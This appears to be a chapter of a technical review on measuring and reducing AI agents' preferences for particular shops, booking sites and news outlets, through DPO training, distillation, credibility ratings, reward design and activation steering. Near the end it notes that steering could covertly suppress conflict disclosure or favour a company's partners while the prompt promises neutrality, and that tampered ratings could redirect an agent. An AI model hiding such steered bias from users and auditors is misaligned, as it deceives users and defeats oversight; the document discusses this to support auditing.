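Song and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for a two-stage method, in which developers first trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that this model scored highly.

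In Song and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contains a shopper's request and two products, each with a title, some text and a source. Suppose the shopper wants a round, grey, washable rug. Product 1, from a shop called Varnis, is round and grey. Product 2, from a shop called Kelto, is round, grey and washable. The better answer is "select 2" and the worse one is "select 1". Neither answer includes any reasoning.

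For each pair, training lowers this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(better) / π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a copy of the model frozen before training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. Song and colleagues set β to 0.1.

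If the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, the expression in square brackets is the change in the log-odds of the better answer. Suppose training raises the model's probability of choosing the washable rug from 40% to 70%. The log-odds rise by 1.25, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Each update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, by an amount proportional to σ(−β × [the same expression]). This factor is 0.5 at the start and still 0.38 when the model chooses the washable rug 99% of the time. Training therefore keeps increasing the model's confidence long after it gets the pair right. Anything in the prompt that helps increase that confidence, including the source, can gain influence.

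### How a source becomes a shortcut

As a simplification, suppose the model's log-odds of choosing Kelto's product equal the support from the two descriptions plus a fixed bonus for the name "Kelto". An update strengthens the influence of the descriptions whichever company has the better product, but it raises the bonus when Kelto's is better and lowers it when Varnis's is better.

If each shop has the better product half the time, the changes to the bonus cancel out. If Kelto has the better product 80% of the time, the bonus grows. The model may then choose Kelto's product even when it is no better than the alternative.

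Song and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They collected 5,000 pairs of real products in which one product met exactly one more requirement than the other. They replaced the original shop names with invented ones, using three pairs of names in separate runs. In each run, they chose one name as the target and gave it to the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs.

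The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 pairs of products that met the same requirements, using requests that were not in the training data. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions. In a second experiment, the target was Amazon and the other shop was eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. The table gives the range of results across models and, for Amazon, across rival shops.

| Share of training pairs in which the target had the better product | Invented target chosen | Amazon chosen |
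|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the invented name had a label effect of about +48 points after training on the 80% set and −47 points after training on the 20% set.

The results for invented sources are good evidence of cause and effect. The three training sets contained the same requests, product descriptions and correct answers, and differed only in which name accompanied which product. The names were new to the models, which showed no preference between them before training. The results also hardly depended on the choice of names; for Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation across the three pairs was at most half a point.

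However, the experiment shows only that training can create a source preference this way, and deployed models may have acquired theirs differently. Song and colleagues found that sources whose items better satisfied requests tended to have higher preference scores, which would fit a learned shortcut. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for academic papers. The models could have learned the shortcut from their training data if it had the same pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what the data contained.

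The same correlation could arise without any shortcut if sites whose items meet more of the listed requirements also have items that are better in ways the checklist doesn't cover.

Models can also acquire a preference in other ways. Blankenstein and colleagues made a model choose an API more often just by training it on text that repeatedly mentioned the API. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, models preferred invented government agencies. That preference must come from what the names suggest, since the agencies have no track record.

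### Why balanced data weakened the preference for Amazon

Training on balanced data brought Amazon's share to within two points of 50% in all nine combinations of model and rival. The label effect for the largest starting preference, Tulu's for Amazon over Etsy, fell from about 25 points to 2. Training on reversed data left every model with a strong preference for the other shop, so a trainer who wants to remove a preference should not train equally hard against it.

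The reason balanced data worked is less obvious. In the simplified model above, balanced data leaves the bonus for a name unchanged, because the updates that raise the bonus cancel those that lower it. The loss measures change from the frozen copy, so it does not penalise a bonus that was there from the start. Training may have strengthened the influence of the product descriptions until Amazon's bonus was rarely large enough to decide the choice.

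If so, the preference for Amazon would still be there and could reappear between products with nearly identical descriptions. Song and colleagues' measure would not detect it, because they recorded only which product had the higher probability and not by how much. Real networks do not separate text and names this neatly, so the explanation is speculative, but a developer could test it in two ways:

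- Measure the label effect in log-odds as well as in choices. If the effect in log-odds stays the same while the choices even out, the bonus has survived.
- Train another copy of the model on the same pairs with the shop names hidden. If that copy also chooses Amazon half the time, balancing the names was unnecessary.

Song and colleagues report only which source the trained models chose. They do not report whether the models still found the better product or whether any other ability changed, so a developer should check both.

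The starting preferences were also fairly mild. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose Amazon in 54% to 57% of pairs, whereas in the earlier label swap it picked products labelled with a favoured shop 72% of the time. Balanced data may work less well against a preference that strong. It may also work less well for an agent that writes out its reasoning, because the models in this experiment learned to answer without doing so.

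### Keeping a preference while removing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues used a different method, distillation, to stop repeated claims from overturning a model's ranking of sources. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Both started as Gemma-3-4B, and the teacher's weights stayed fixed.

The student saw each pair of contradictory tables in two versions, one with each table appearing once and the other with one of the tables repeated. The teacher saw only the version without repetition. The loss has two parts:

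loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the first answer probability p and the student gives it q, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p and q are equal. The first part of the loss keeps the student's original preferences in place, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

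Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 60%. The student also gives it 60% without repetition, but only 30% when the competing table appears twice. The first part of the loss is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. Training reduces the loss by moving the 30% towards 60%. (An appendix gives the weight of the first part as 200, which must be a misprint, since the second part would then have a negative weight.)

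This method uses the model's own behaviour without repetition as the target, so nobody has to decide which answer is right. The 1,500 training examples covered 12 invented people, organisations and other entities, and were attributed only to newspapers and private individuals. After this training, the researchers trained for 200 more steps on the first part of the loss alone to restore more of the original preferences. They ran the whole procedure seven times with different entities and averaged the results.

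They tested with the remaining 361 entities and two types of source absent from training, government agencies and social-media users. They also added their earlier instruction to assess the sources' credibility, but left out its sentence about repetition. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a government source over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
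| Change when the table without a source appears twice | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for a government source over a social-media user | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Change when the user's table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the comparison with no source and by 78.3% in the comparison with a social-media user. This restored the original order, with the government's claim about 2 points ahead of a repeated social-media claim. Since neither type of source appeared in the training data, the model seems to have learned something general about repetition.

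The method was less successful at keeping the preferences as they were. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government source over no source, while its preference for the government over social-media users nearly tripled. Measured against the original preferences, the steering errors are about −8 and +6 points, respectively.

The added instruction to consider credibility may explain the increase. The table compares the original model without the instruction to the trained model with it, so it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the instruction. A full test would also include the trained model without the instruction and the original model with it. The test covered only one small model choosing between two answers, and Schuster and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works in more realistic tasks.

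A variation on this method could reduce the label effect directly. The teacher would see a list of hotels with the booking sites hidden, and the student would learn to give the same answers with the sites visible. This would also remove any influence the names should have, and the teacher might still recognise some sites even with the names hidden.

### Teaching a model to follow credibility ratings

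An older approach trains a model to use ratings that someone else supplies. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time made little use of credibility ratings in their prompts. They created about 15,000 training examples in which each document was rated high, medium or low. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers, had it write explanations that referred to the ratings, and fine-tuned three models to produce those explanations.

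The ratings in the training data reflected only how relevant each document was to the question. The ratings in the tests also reflected the document's age and the reliability of its source. A document started with a relevance score from 1 to 3 and lost points if it was old. Its final rating was the lower of the resulting score and its source's reliability score. A highly relevant article from an unreliable site would therefore get the lowest rating.

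One test asked questions about the news and supplied articles, 75% of which were fake. LLaMA-2-7B answered 17.9% of the questions correctly without ratings, 21.3% with them, and 44.2% after training. A version fine-tuned on similar data without ratings or explanations scored 38.3% when it received ratings in the test, so some of the gain from training came from extra practice at answering questions from documents.

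The ratings in this test were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves and could give them all a low reliability rating. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves open the crucial problem of assessing credibility. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility automatically from how well each document agrees with the others. This avoids manual rating but could reward a false claim that appears on many sites.

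This approach is appealing because it keeps the target outside the weights. A developer could train a model once to follow ratings, and each user could then supply their own. If a booking site became less reliable, someone could lower its rating without retraining the model. For the same reason, anyone who could tamper with the ratings could redirect the agent's choices.

### Rewarding search agents for better evidence

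Developers now often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a score. Many of these scores depend only on the final answer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, a language model compares the agent's answer with the correct one. An agent that reaches the right answer from a poor source therefore gets the same score as one that reaches it from a good source.

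In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, but in a third of them the agent cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source, so the citations looked like independent support but were not.

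They trained a small model to grade answers from 1 to 7 by asking a series of questions, stopping at the first failure:

- Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
- Does it cite at least two?
- Do they come from independent origins?
- Does the answer notice any disagreement between the documents?
- Does it combine the evidence properly, or say which source holds which view?
- If sources disagree, does it weigh their authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent?

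Qwen3-8B was then trained with these grades as the only reward. The retrieved documents stayed the same throughout, so the model could improve only by using them better. On 512 searches, Qwen3-8B's average grade from an independent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

This is one of the closest attempts to train a search agent on source quality, but authority affects the grade only at the last question, and only when sources disagree. About 60% of answers still failed before reaching the question about combining evidence, so much of the improvement could have come from citing more documents and noticing conflicts. The grades also do not measure whether an answer is true, and the experiment did not test whether the model's preference for particular outlets changed. Training an agent to weigh authority could strengthen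 its preference for famous names, so a developer using this method should measure the label effect before and after training.

Other projects reward different aspects of evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) lets agents that reach the correct answer earn an additional reward for thorough, well-cited reasoning. *SOAR* (2026) uses "source-aware" reinforcement learning, but the sources it distinguishes are retrieved evidence and the model's own memory, not different outlets.

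In the controlled comparisons in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), rewarding only the final answer worked as well as or better than more complex reward schemes in most settings. Rewarding individual steps sometimes improved one aspect of an agent's searching while making another worse.

### Choices in building the training data

A developer who builds training pairs from ordinary search results may create the shortcut by accident. In one test, Llama-4-Maverick chose between shopping results from a favoured and an avoided source, and one result met an extra requirement. The better item came from the favoured source in 87% of the decided comparisons. Training on those pairs unchanged would resemble training on Song and colleagues' 80% set. The developer should therefore count how often each source has the better item before training, and either select pairs to balance the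 sources or reassign the labels.

Training can take little compute. Each of Schuster and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Song and colleagues showed the model each of their 5,000 pairs in both orders and went through the data four times. They took at most eight pairs from any one request to keep a few requests from dominating the data. They also saved copies of the model at preset points during training. A developer can test each copy for the label effect and the ability to find better items, then use the earliest copy that meets both targets.

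The choice of training sources depends on how widely the change should apply. Song and colleagues report no tests on shops that were missing from the training data, so training on Amazon and Etsy may have no effect on preferences for Booking.com and Expedia. A developer who wants a general change should include many sources, by both name and web address, and keep some out of training to test whether the effect carries over. The developer should also test the model on unrelated tasks, because narrow training can affect other behaviour.

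The product descriptions, requests and correct answers should be the same in every version of the training set. A copy of the model trained with the source names hidden would then control for the effects of extra training.

A drawback of reassigning real shop names is that it teaches the model to disregard true information, such as a shop's usual prices, which would help when a listing omits the price. To prevent this, a developer could include two kinds of pair in the training data. In some, the listings would omit the price, and the correct answer would depend on what each shop really charges. In the others, both prices would be visible, and each shop would have the better product equally often. The model might then learn to rely on the name only when the listing leaves something out.

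## Shifting the preference through the model's internal activations

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, can change which of two sources the model follows. Most of the evidence, however, concerns documents or the model's own memory rather than sources such as shops or newspapers. Yu and colleagues studied whether a model answers from a retrieved passage or from its own memory, as did Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied which of two contradictory documents a model answers from, regardless of who published them. Liao and Cao did study named news outlets, but they measured judgments of credibility, not choices.

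None of the four papers steered an agent choosing between hotels or products. They explain how to build and test such an intervention, but don't show how well it would work for those choices.

### Finding a direction and adding it

As a model reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer adds its results to that list. A direction is another list of the same length, and steering adds a multiple of it to the model's numbers.

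Lou and colleagues find and apply a direction as follows:

1. Write each question in two versions. One is the question alone, such as "What is the capital of France?" The other puts a false statement before it, such as "The capital of France is Lyon."
2. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly when they stand alone, even after rewording, but answers with the false statement when it is present.
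3. Run both versions, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and average them separately for the two versions.
4. Choose the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 10 of 32.
5. Subtract the average with the false statement from the average without it. The result points towards answering from memory.
6. When the model receives a new question with a passage, add a multiple of this direction at the last token of the prompt. A negative multiple pushes towards the passage.

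They choose the multiple on one set of questions and report results on another.

For example, suppose a model keeps only two numbers per token, and they average (4, 1) when a hotel listing carries Booking.com's name and (1, 5) when the same listing carries Expedia's. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −4). This difference has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, −0.8).

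The developer scores a new listing along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A listing with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Steering it away from Booking.com with a strength of 2 means subtracting 2 × (0.6, −0.8), which gives (0.8, 2.6) and lowers the score by exactly 2, to −1.6. The score would fall by 2 even if this direction had no effect on the model's choices, so a changed score is no evidence that steering worked, and the developer has to check what the model chooses.

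The pairs of prompts determine what the direction represents. In the France example, only one version has a passage, so the direction may partly represent the presence of any passage. Lou and colleagues tested this by fitting another direction with irrelevant passages in place of the false ones. This second direction produced 48% to 82% of the original direction's gain in remembered answers on four sets of questions. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from something more general than a conflict between two answers. A developer working on booking sites could avoid the problem by showing one hotel at a time and changing only the site's name.

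Yu and colleagues avoid it by giving the model a passage in both runs. One passage supports the remembered answer and the other contradicts it. For each pair, they subtract one run's activations from the other's, then find the line along which these differences vary most, the first principal component. This calculation does not use the model's eventual choices.

Liao and Cao took their direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Theirs had 28,672 features and used only 32 at a time. They picked a feature that was active for the *National Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*, and whose activation rose as the model's credibility score fell (a correlation of −0.84). When they trained the autoencoder five times from different starting points, a similar feature appeared each time, though not in the same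 place.

The studies also scale the push differently. Assefa and Cho multiply it by the typical size of the activations at each token, so that it has a similar relative effect everywhere. Yu and colleagues use the typical difference between their paired runs as one unit. Strength values therefore can't be compared across the studies.

### Reading a signal is different from changing behaviour

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. It can predict accurately even when the information it uses doesn't influence the behaviour of interest.

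Liao and Cao found that a probe could separate respected outlets from tabloids perfectly at every layer, including the first. With only eight outlets, the probe could learn which names belonged to which group, so its accuracy doesn't show that the first layer represents credibility. When the researchers gave the outlets random labels, the probe still learned them with 64% accuracy on average.

They then tested which layers affect the judgment by copying activations from one run into another. They took the last token's activations from an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name and inserted them into a run on the same article under the *National Enquirer*'s name. Their measure is the share of the difference in credibility that came across:

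transfer = (score after copying − *Enquirer*'s own score) / (*Daily Mail*'s own score − *Enquirer*'s own score)

Transfer was 0.05 or less up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. The *Daily Mail* averages +1.48 in log-odds and the *Enquirer* −4.59, so a transfer of 0.85 would raise the *Enquirer* to about +0.6, and the chance that the model calls it credible from 1% to about 64%.

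Transfer necessarily reaches 1 at the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that layer's activations. The jump at layer 19 is more informative, but it only shows when the judgment reaches the last token. Earlier layers may already encode the judgment at other tokens.

Yu and colleagues directly compared reading and steering. They measured how well several signals predicted which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give when a passage contradicted what the model remembered, for example when it remembered Paris but the passage gave Rome as the answer. Their metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen case of one outcome above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

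Although the learned direction was better for steering, position along it had an AUC of only 0.593 on 112 clear choices. The overall size of the change in activations between the two runs had an AUC of 0.960. The difference between the model's scores for the two answers reached 0.992, but that difference is nearly equivalent to the choice itself.

This makes sense because the size of a change indicates how strongly the passage affected the model but not which way to push it. On a second set of questions, size again predicted better than the learned direction for Llama, but the two did about equally well at picking out the rare remembered answers in Qwen2.5-7B.

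A single direction can also both predict a model's choice of source and change it. Assefa and Cho found one in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, that predicted which document the answer came from with an AUC of 0.994, and adding it changed many of the answers. However, it worked best at the tokens where the model was writing the answer, and other measurements suggested that a preference between the answers existed in earlier layers. The probe may have partly detected a decision that the model had already made.

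### Control pushes of equal size

Any large enough change to a model's activations might change its answers. To show that a particular direction matters, researchers compare it with other changes of the same size at the same tokens and layers. Yu and colleagues did this with 120 questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far each change to the last third of the layers shifted the model towards the remembered answer. The figures for the controls are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

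| Push | What it tests | Shift in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | The intervention itself | 0.41 |
| Radial: changes the overall size of the activations | Whether size alone is enough | 0.09 |
| Shuffled layers: gives each layer another layer's direction | Whether the direction has to match the layer | 0.06 |
| Random direction, averaged over 20 draws | Whether any disturbance is enough | 0.00 |

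The learned direction also worked in the middle third of the layers, where it shifted the score by 0.31, but had almost no effect in the first third. Steering for sentiment, format or language was instead strongest in the early layers. A developer who tested only one layer could therefore miss a direction that works.

These shifts are modest. If two answers were each one token long, a shift of 0.41 in the difference between their log scores would multiply the odds by about 1.5. On a separate set of 110 questions that Llama had answered from memory, steering towards the passage changed 24 answers. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed none.

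Two other controls did better than random. A push aimed directly at raising the score of the passage's answer changed 12 of the 110 answers, and a radial push that took its sign from the learned direction changed 18. The learned direction's advantage over the radial push came more from disturbing fewer unrelated answers than from the number of answers it changed.

Steering changed 215 of OLMo-2's 1,000 answers. Only 500 of the 1,000 had started as the remembered answer and could move to the passage, so steering changed 43% of the answers it could, compared with 22% in Llama. The average shift in score was about the same in both models (0.39 and 0.41), so the difference in percentages probably depends on how many answers were already close to switching.

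The effect also appeared in longer answers. When OLMo-2 wrote a few sentences in response to each of 200 questions, 12.5% of its claims came from the passage without steering. Steering towards the passage raised this share to 51.0%, and steering towards memory lowered it to 4.2%.

Some of the numbers in Yu and colleagues' appendix are oddly regular. In one table, the early-layer results for three models are identical to three decimal places, and most of the other effects rise in steps of exactly 0.005. Measured effects are seldom this regular, so the exact effect sizes should count as provisional until another group repeats the experiments.

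### Weakening the influence of news outlets

The result most relevant to source preference comes from a simpler test. Liao and Cao added their low-credibility direction to the model's activations for screenshots from the four respected outlets, but not for those from the tabloids. For poorly sourced articles, the respected outlets' lead over the tabloids fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 in log-odds. The average score of a poorly sourced article from a respected outlet fell from +1.58 to −0.76, which corresponds to a drop from 83% to 32% in the probability that the model would call it credible.

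The model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing quality. If that figure refers to the steered articles, good sourcing now added about 2.5 to the score of an article from a respected outlet, down from 3.3. The score of a well-sourced article from one of these outlets would then fall from +4.87 to about +1.7, which still means an 85% chance of being called credible. By the same estimate, the Source-Override Index falls from 1.79 to about 1.1, so the outlet would still matter slightly more than the evidence.

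Stronger steering reduced the lead to 0.23, too small to distinguish from zero. But the researchers steered only the respected outlets' scores, and only downwards, so Reuters and the BBC fell to the tabloids' level. The model then treated the outlets equally, but its judgments were no more accurate. A developer who wants a particular outcome therefore has to specify the final scores as well as the gap between them.

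Finding the right steering strength takes some trial and error. For the *New York Times*, a strength of 32 lowered the score from 6.25 to 4.81, and a strength of 64 lowered it to 2.62. Doubling the strength more than doubled the effect. At 64, the model would still call the newspaper credible 93% of the time.

Steering along the direction also lowered the scores of outlets that weren't used to choose it. Liao and Cao made screenshots for seven more outlets and steered the four respected ones: NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and PBS NewsHour. Each unit of strength lowered their scores by 61% as much as it had lowered the original outlets' scores. A strength chosen to lower the original group's scores by 3 would therefore lower the new group's by about 1.8, so a strength that meets the target for the original outlets may fall well short for new ones. The result suggests that the direction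 represents credibility more generally, but four outlets are a small sample.

Liao and Cao do not report a control with a push of the same size in a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the 41% depends on their particular direction. As expected, the effect did grow with the strength of the push, and a feature for high credibility had the opposite effect.

The direction cannot correct errors about individual outlets, such as the *Daily Mail*. A developer could try keeping a table of outlets and applying a different strength to each, but the corrections would then come from the table rather than the direction. Someone would have to build the table, justify the strengths in it and identify each outlet when it appeared. On a page of ten search results, the developer would also have to limit each adjustment to the tokens of one result. None of the four studies tested this.

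### Moving a model from one document to another

Assefa and Cho gave Qwen3.5-0.8B pairs of documents that contradicted each other on one fact. In one pair, the first document said that Ireland gained independence in 1922 and the second said 1985. They computed their direction by averaging the activations from runs in which the model answered from the second document and subtracting the average from runs in which it answered from the first.

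They tested it on 100 new questions, with the documents in both orders. Without steering, the model answered from document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Steering towards document 2 raised this to 74.7%, and steering equally strongly towards document 1 lowered it to 32.2%. Steering in random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Nearly all the changes were in the intended direction. When steered towards document 2, the model switched 41 answers to document 2 and one the other way.

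The two pushes moved the preference by about 1.0 and 0.8 in log-odds, so this direction worked almost equally well both ways. However, the steered percentages exclude answers that the researchers could not attribute to one document, including those that became unclear under steering.

The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model. Steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random direction. It also changed the wording of 83 answers, compared with 39 for the random direction, which means much of its effect was not on the choice of document. But the nominal strength was 0.05 in Gemma, compared with 3 in Qwen, and steering covered only the response in Gemma, whereas in Qwen it also covered the end of the prompt. Because of these differences, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model itself.

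The direction also poses a problem for a shopping agent because it separates two documents in a prompt and has no connection with a publisher's name. Assefa and Cho describe a closely related signal as tied to the documents' positions. A direction fitted on lists of hotels might push the agent towards a later result rather than a particular site. To prevent this, the developer would need to vary each site's position while fitting the direction and measure the label effect in every position.

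Assefa and Cho found a separate direction, in a later layer, that can make the model tell the user that the documents disagree. Changing which document the model follows does not have this effect. They tested the direction on 109 questions where the model had ignored an instruction to point out conflicts. With this direction alone, the model acknowledged the conflict in up to 29 answers. Adding another direction, which made the model less likely to settle on one side, raised the number to 46.

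### How far the strength can be adjusted

Lou and colleagues steered four models at varying strengths, using questions paired with passages that contradicted the correct answer. The table shows how often each model gave only the remembered answer, or only the passage's answer, before and after it was steered toward that answer.

| Model | Memory, before | Memory, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
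|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

The same procedure shifted Gemma 48 points towards memory and Qwen 8, while Qwen moved further towards the passage. A developer therefore has to measure each model in both directions.

As a control, the researchers built a direction from a random split of the data. Adding it to the activations changed these rates by no more than 1.5 points. This test may be weak because two random halves have nearly the same average, so the vector between them is very short. Unless the researchers lengthened it, the control push was much smaller than the real one. The equal-size controls described above avoid this problem.

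Averaged over many questions, the rates changed smoothly as the strength increased, but individual answers often passed through a confused stage. For example, one passage said that Brooklyn had joined Mexico and the United States to form NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. As the push towards the passage increased, Gemma first answered Canada, then answered Brooklyn but added that this was incorrect, and finally just answered Brooklyn. A medium strength may produce a muddled answer instead of a balanced one.

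Lou and colleagues also describe three ways steering failed. Sometimes the answer did not change. When a passage placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, even strong steering towards memory left the answer as Africa. Sometimes the model combined both answers, saying that the *Titanic* sank "at the Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean". Sometimes it gave neither answer. Asked when the military last drafted people, it answered with the Vietnam War instead of the remembered 1973 or the passage's seventh century.

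Strong steering also produced fewer valid outputs, which can make it look more effective than it is. On one set of questions, Llama's rate of remembered answers rose from 46.7% to 72.4%, but the number of valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 749. If the percentages cover only valid outputs, as the paper's table suggests, the model gave about 489 remembered answers before steering and 542 afterwards. Out of all 1,047 questions, that is a gain of about 5 percentage points, not 26. The same calculation removes the gain on two of the other three sets. Researchers should count invalid outputs as failures, or at least report both rates.

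A direction learned from one set of questions worked on others, but unevenly. In Llama, it increased how often the model answered from memory by 68 percentage points on one new set and by 3 on another. Lou and colleagues also applied it to longer tasks, including answering from retrieved documents. Llama's largest increase, from 62% to 82%, was on a test that supplies deliberately false documents. The test counts an answer as correct if it repeats them, so the higher score means that Llama followed the documents more often, not that it was more accurate. On a test with ordinary web results, the score rose from 23.7% to 25.8%.

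The paper defines positive strengths as pushes towards memory, but in its examples from these longer tasks, positive strengths made the models rely more on the documents. Anyone reusing the method should therefore also check on their own data which way a positive strength pushes the model before choosing a strength.

### Compared with writing an instruction

Only developers who run their own model can steer it, but they need little data or hardware. Assefa and Cho fitted their Qwen direction on 235 answers, and Liao and Cao used a single graphics card. However, a direction is specific to one model. Yu and colleagues transferred theirs between Llama and Qwen and kept about 84% of its effect, but they first had to match the two models' activations using 500 prompts. A developer can reuse an instruction unchanged with a new model, but still needs to retest it.

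The only direct comparison of strength favours the instruction, since telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the respected outlets' lead by 89%. Liao and Cao's stronger steering setting cut it by about 96%, but they report retained sensitivity to sourcing only for the weaker setting. An instruction can also introduce a new criterion, such as the lowest price, whereas steering can only strengthen or weaken something the model already represents.

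In principle, steering's main advantage is precision. A developer can raise the steering strength in small steps until the label effect reaches the target, whereas a small change in an instruction's wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. In practice, the same strength has different effects on different outlets, questions and models.

It is harder to judge whether instructions or steering vectors are easier to inspect. Anyone can read an instruction, but reading it doesn't show how the model will respond. Specialists can check which outlets activate a direction and which layers it affects, and they can use it as a probe without steering. Assefa and Cho suggest monitoring for answers that follow one of two conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict. Users, though, can't see a steering vector. Assefa and Cho warn that the same method could suppress the disclosure of conflicts,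 and a booking company could presumably use it to favour its partners while the agent's written instructions still promised neutrality. An auditor who read only the prompt would miss this, but a label swap on the running system could reveal it.

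## Checking that the shift is real and lasts

Instructions, training and activation steering work in different ways, but a developer can check all three with the same procedure. Each step rules out a different explanation for an apparent success.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim, the target and the acceptable error before the test | Picking whichever result looks best afterwards |
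| Randomise the requests and run all conditions over the same period | Differences between requests, or a change in the model between runs |
| Include an unchanged control and a placebo | An effect that any added text, extra training or disturbance would produce |
| Test on new sources, subjects and wordings | A change limited to the examples used in development |
| Repeat the test in the full agent | An effect that appears only in a simplified task |
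| Repeat the test later | An effect that fades, or ends when the model changes |

The developer needs a claim specific enough to test, for example that the instruction brings the label effect between Booking.com and Expedia to within 10 points of zero in hotel searches. "The instruction reduces bias" is too vague. The developer should also decide in advance which result is the main one and how to count unreadable answers and runs with no selection.

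Ideally, the developer runs every request under every condition, in random order, so that differences between requests cancel out. If that costs too much, the developer can assign each request to one condition at random.

### Placebo interventions

An instruction can change a model's choices for reasons unrelated to what the instruction says. In the hiring experiments in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to include its reasoning made it up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. The researchers had hoped to reduce the difference between men and women without otherwise changing the results.

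If the real instruction is "Judge each hotel on price and facilities and ignore the booking site," a placebo should be about as long, appear in the same place and also tell the agent to do something, such as "List the hotels you select in ascending order and separate them with commas." A second placebo could ask the agent to read each result carefully before selecting. If this second placebo works as well as the real instruction, the agent only needed a reminder to take care, and mentioning the booking site added nothing.

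The control for training is to train another copy of the model on the same examples with the source names shuffled. The control for activation steering is to add a vector of equal size in a random direction.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used a placebo to check a steering result. They studied whether models abandon a correct trivia answer when a note attributes a wrong answer to "the verified source". The conflict is therefore between a note and the model's own memory, not between two outlets. They fitted a direction by comparing activations with and without such notes, then added it to questions that came with no note. At the strongest setting for each of five models, between 10.6% and 58.8% of correct answers changed to the wrong one. For the placebo, they fitted a direction in the same way from a plain factual statement padded to the length of the note.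 Adding that direction changed at most 2.9% of answers.

The 10.6% result came from Gemma-4. When Kumar and Chopra reran the same configuration, they got 1.7%, almost the same as Gemma's placebo result of 1.5%, and they did not count it as a success.

### Held-out requests, sources and wordings

A developer who tries 30 wordings and keeps the best one needs to test it on new requests, just as when choosing a steering strength. When Kumar and Chopra tested an existing steering method, they fitted it on 800 questions, chose its layer and strength on another 200, and measured the result on 512 more.

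They were less strict with their own method, reporting some of its main results from the best setting they tried. They warn that the confidence intervals do not account for this selection. In a separate check that split the questions in half, 46 of 48 measurements fell within 3.5 points of their reference values. That is reassuring, but some of those runs used different layers or strengths from the main experiments, and the answers to individual questions no longer exist, so nobody can trace the discrepancies. A developer should keep every response, along with its date, model version and exact prompt.

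The training and test data should be split by request. If a search for a round grey rug produces eight pairs of rugs, and six go into training and two into the test, the test includes a request that the model has already practised on. Song and colleagues avoided this in their training experiment by using 835 requests for training, 252 for validation and 292 for the final test, with no overlap.

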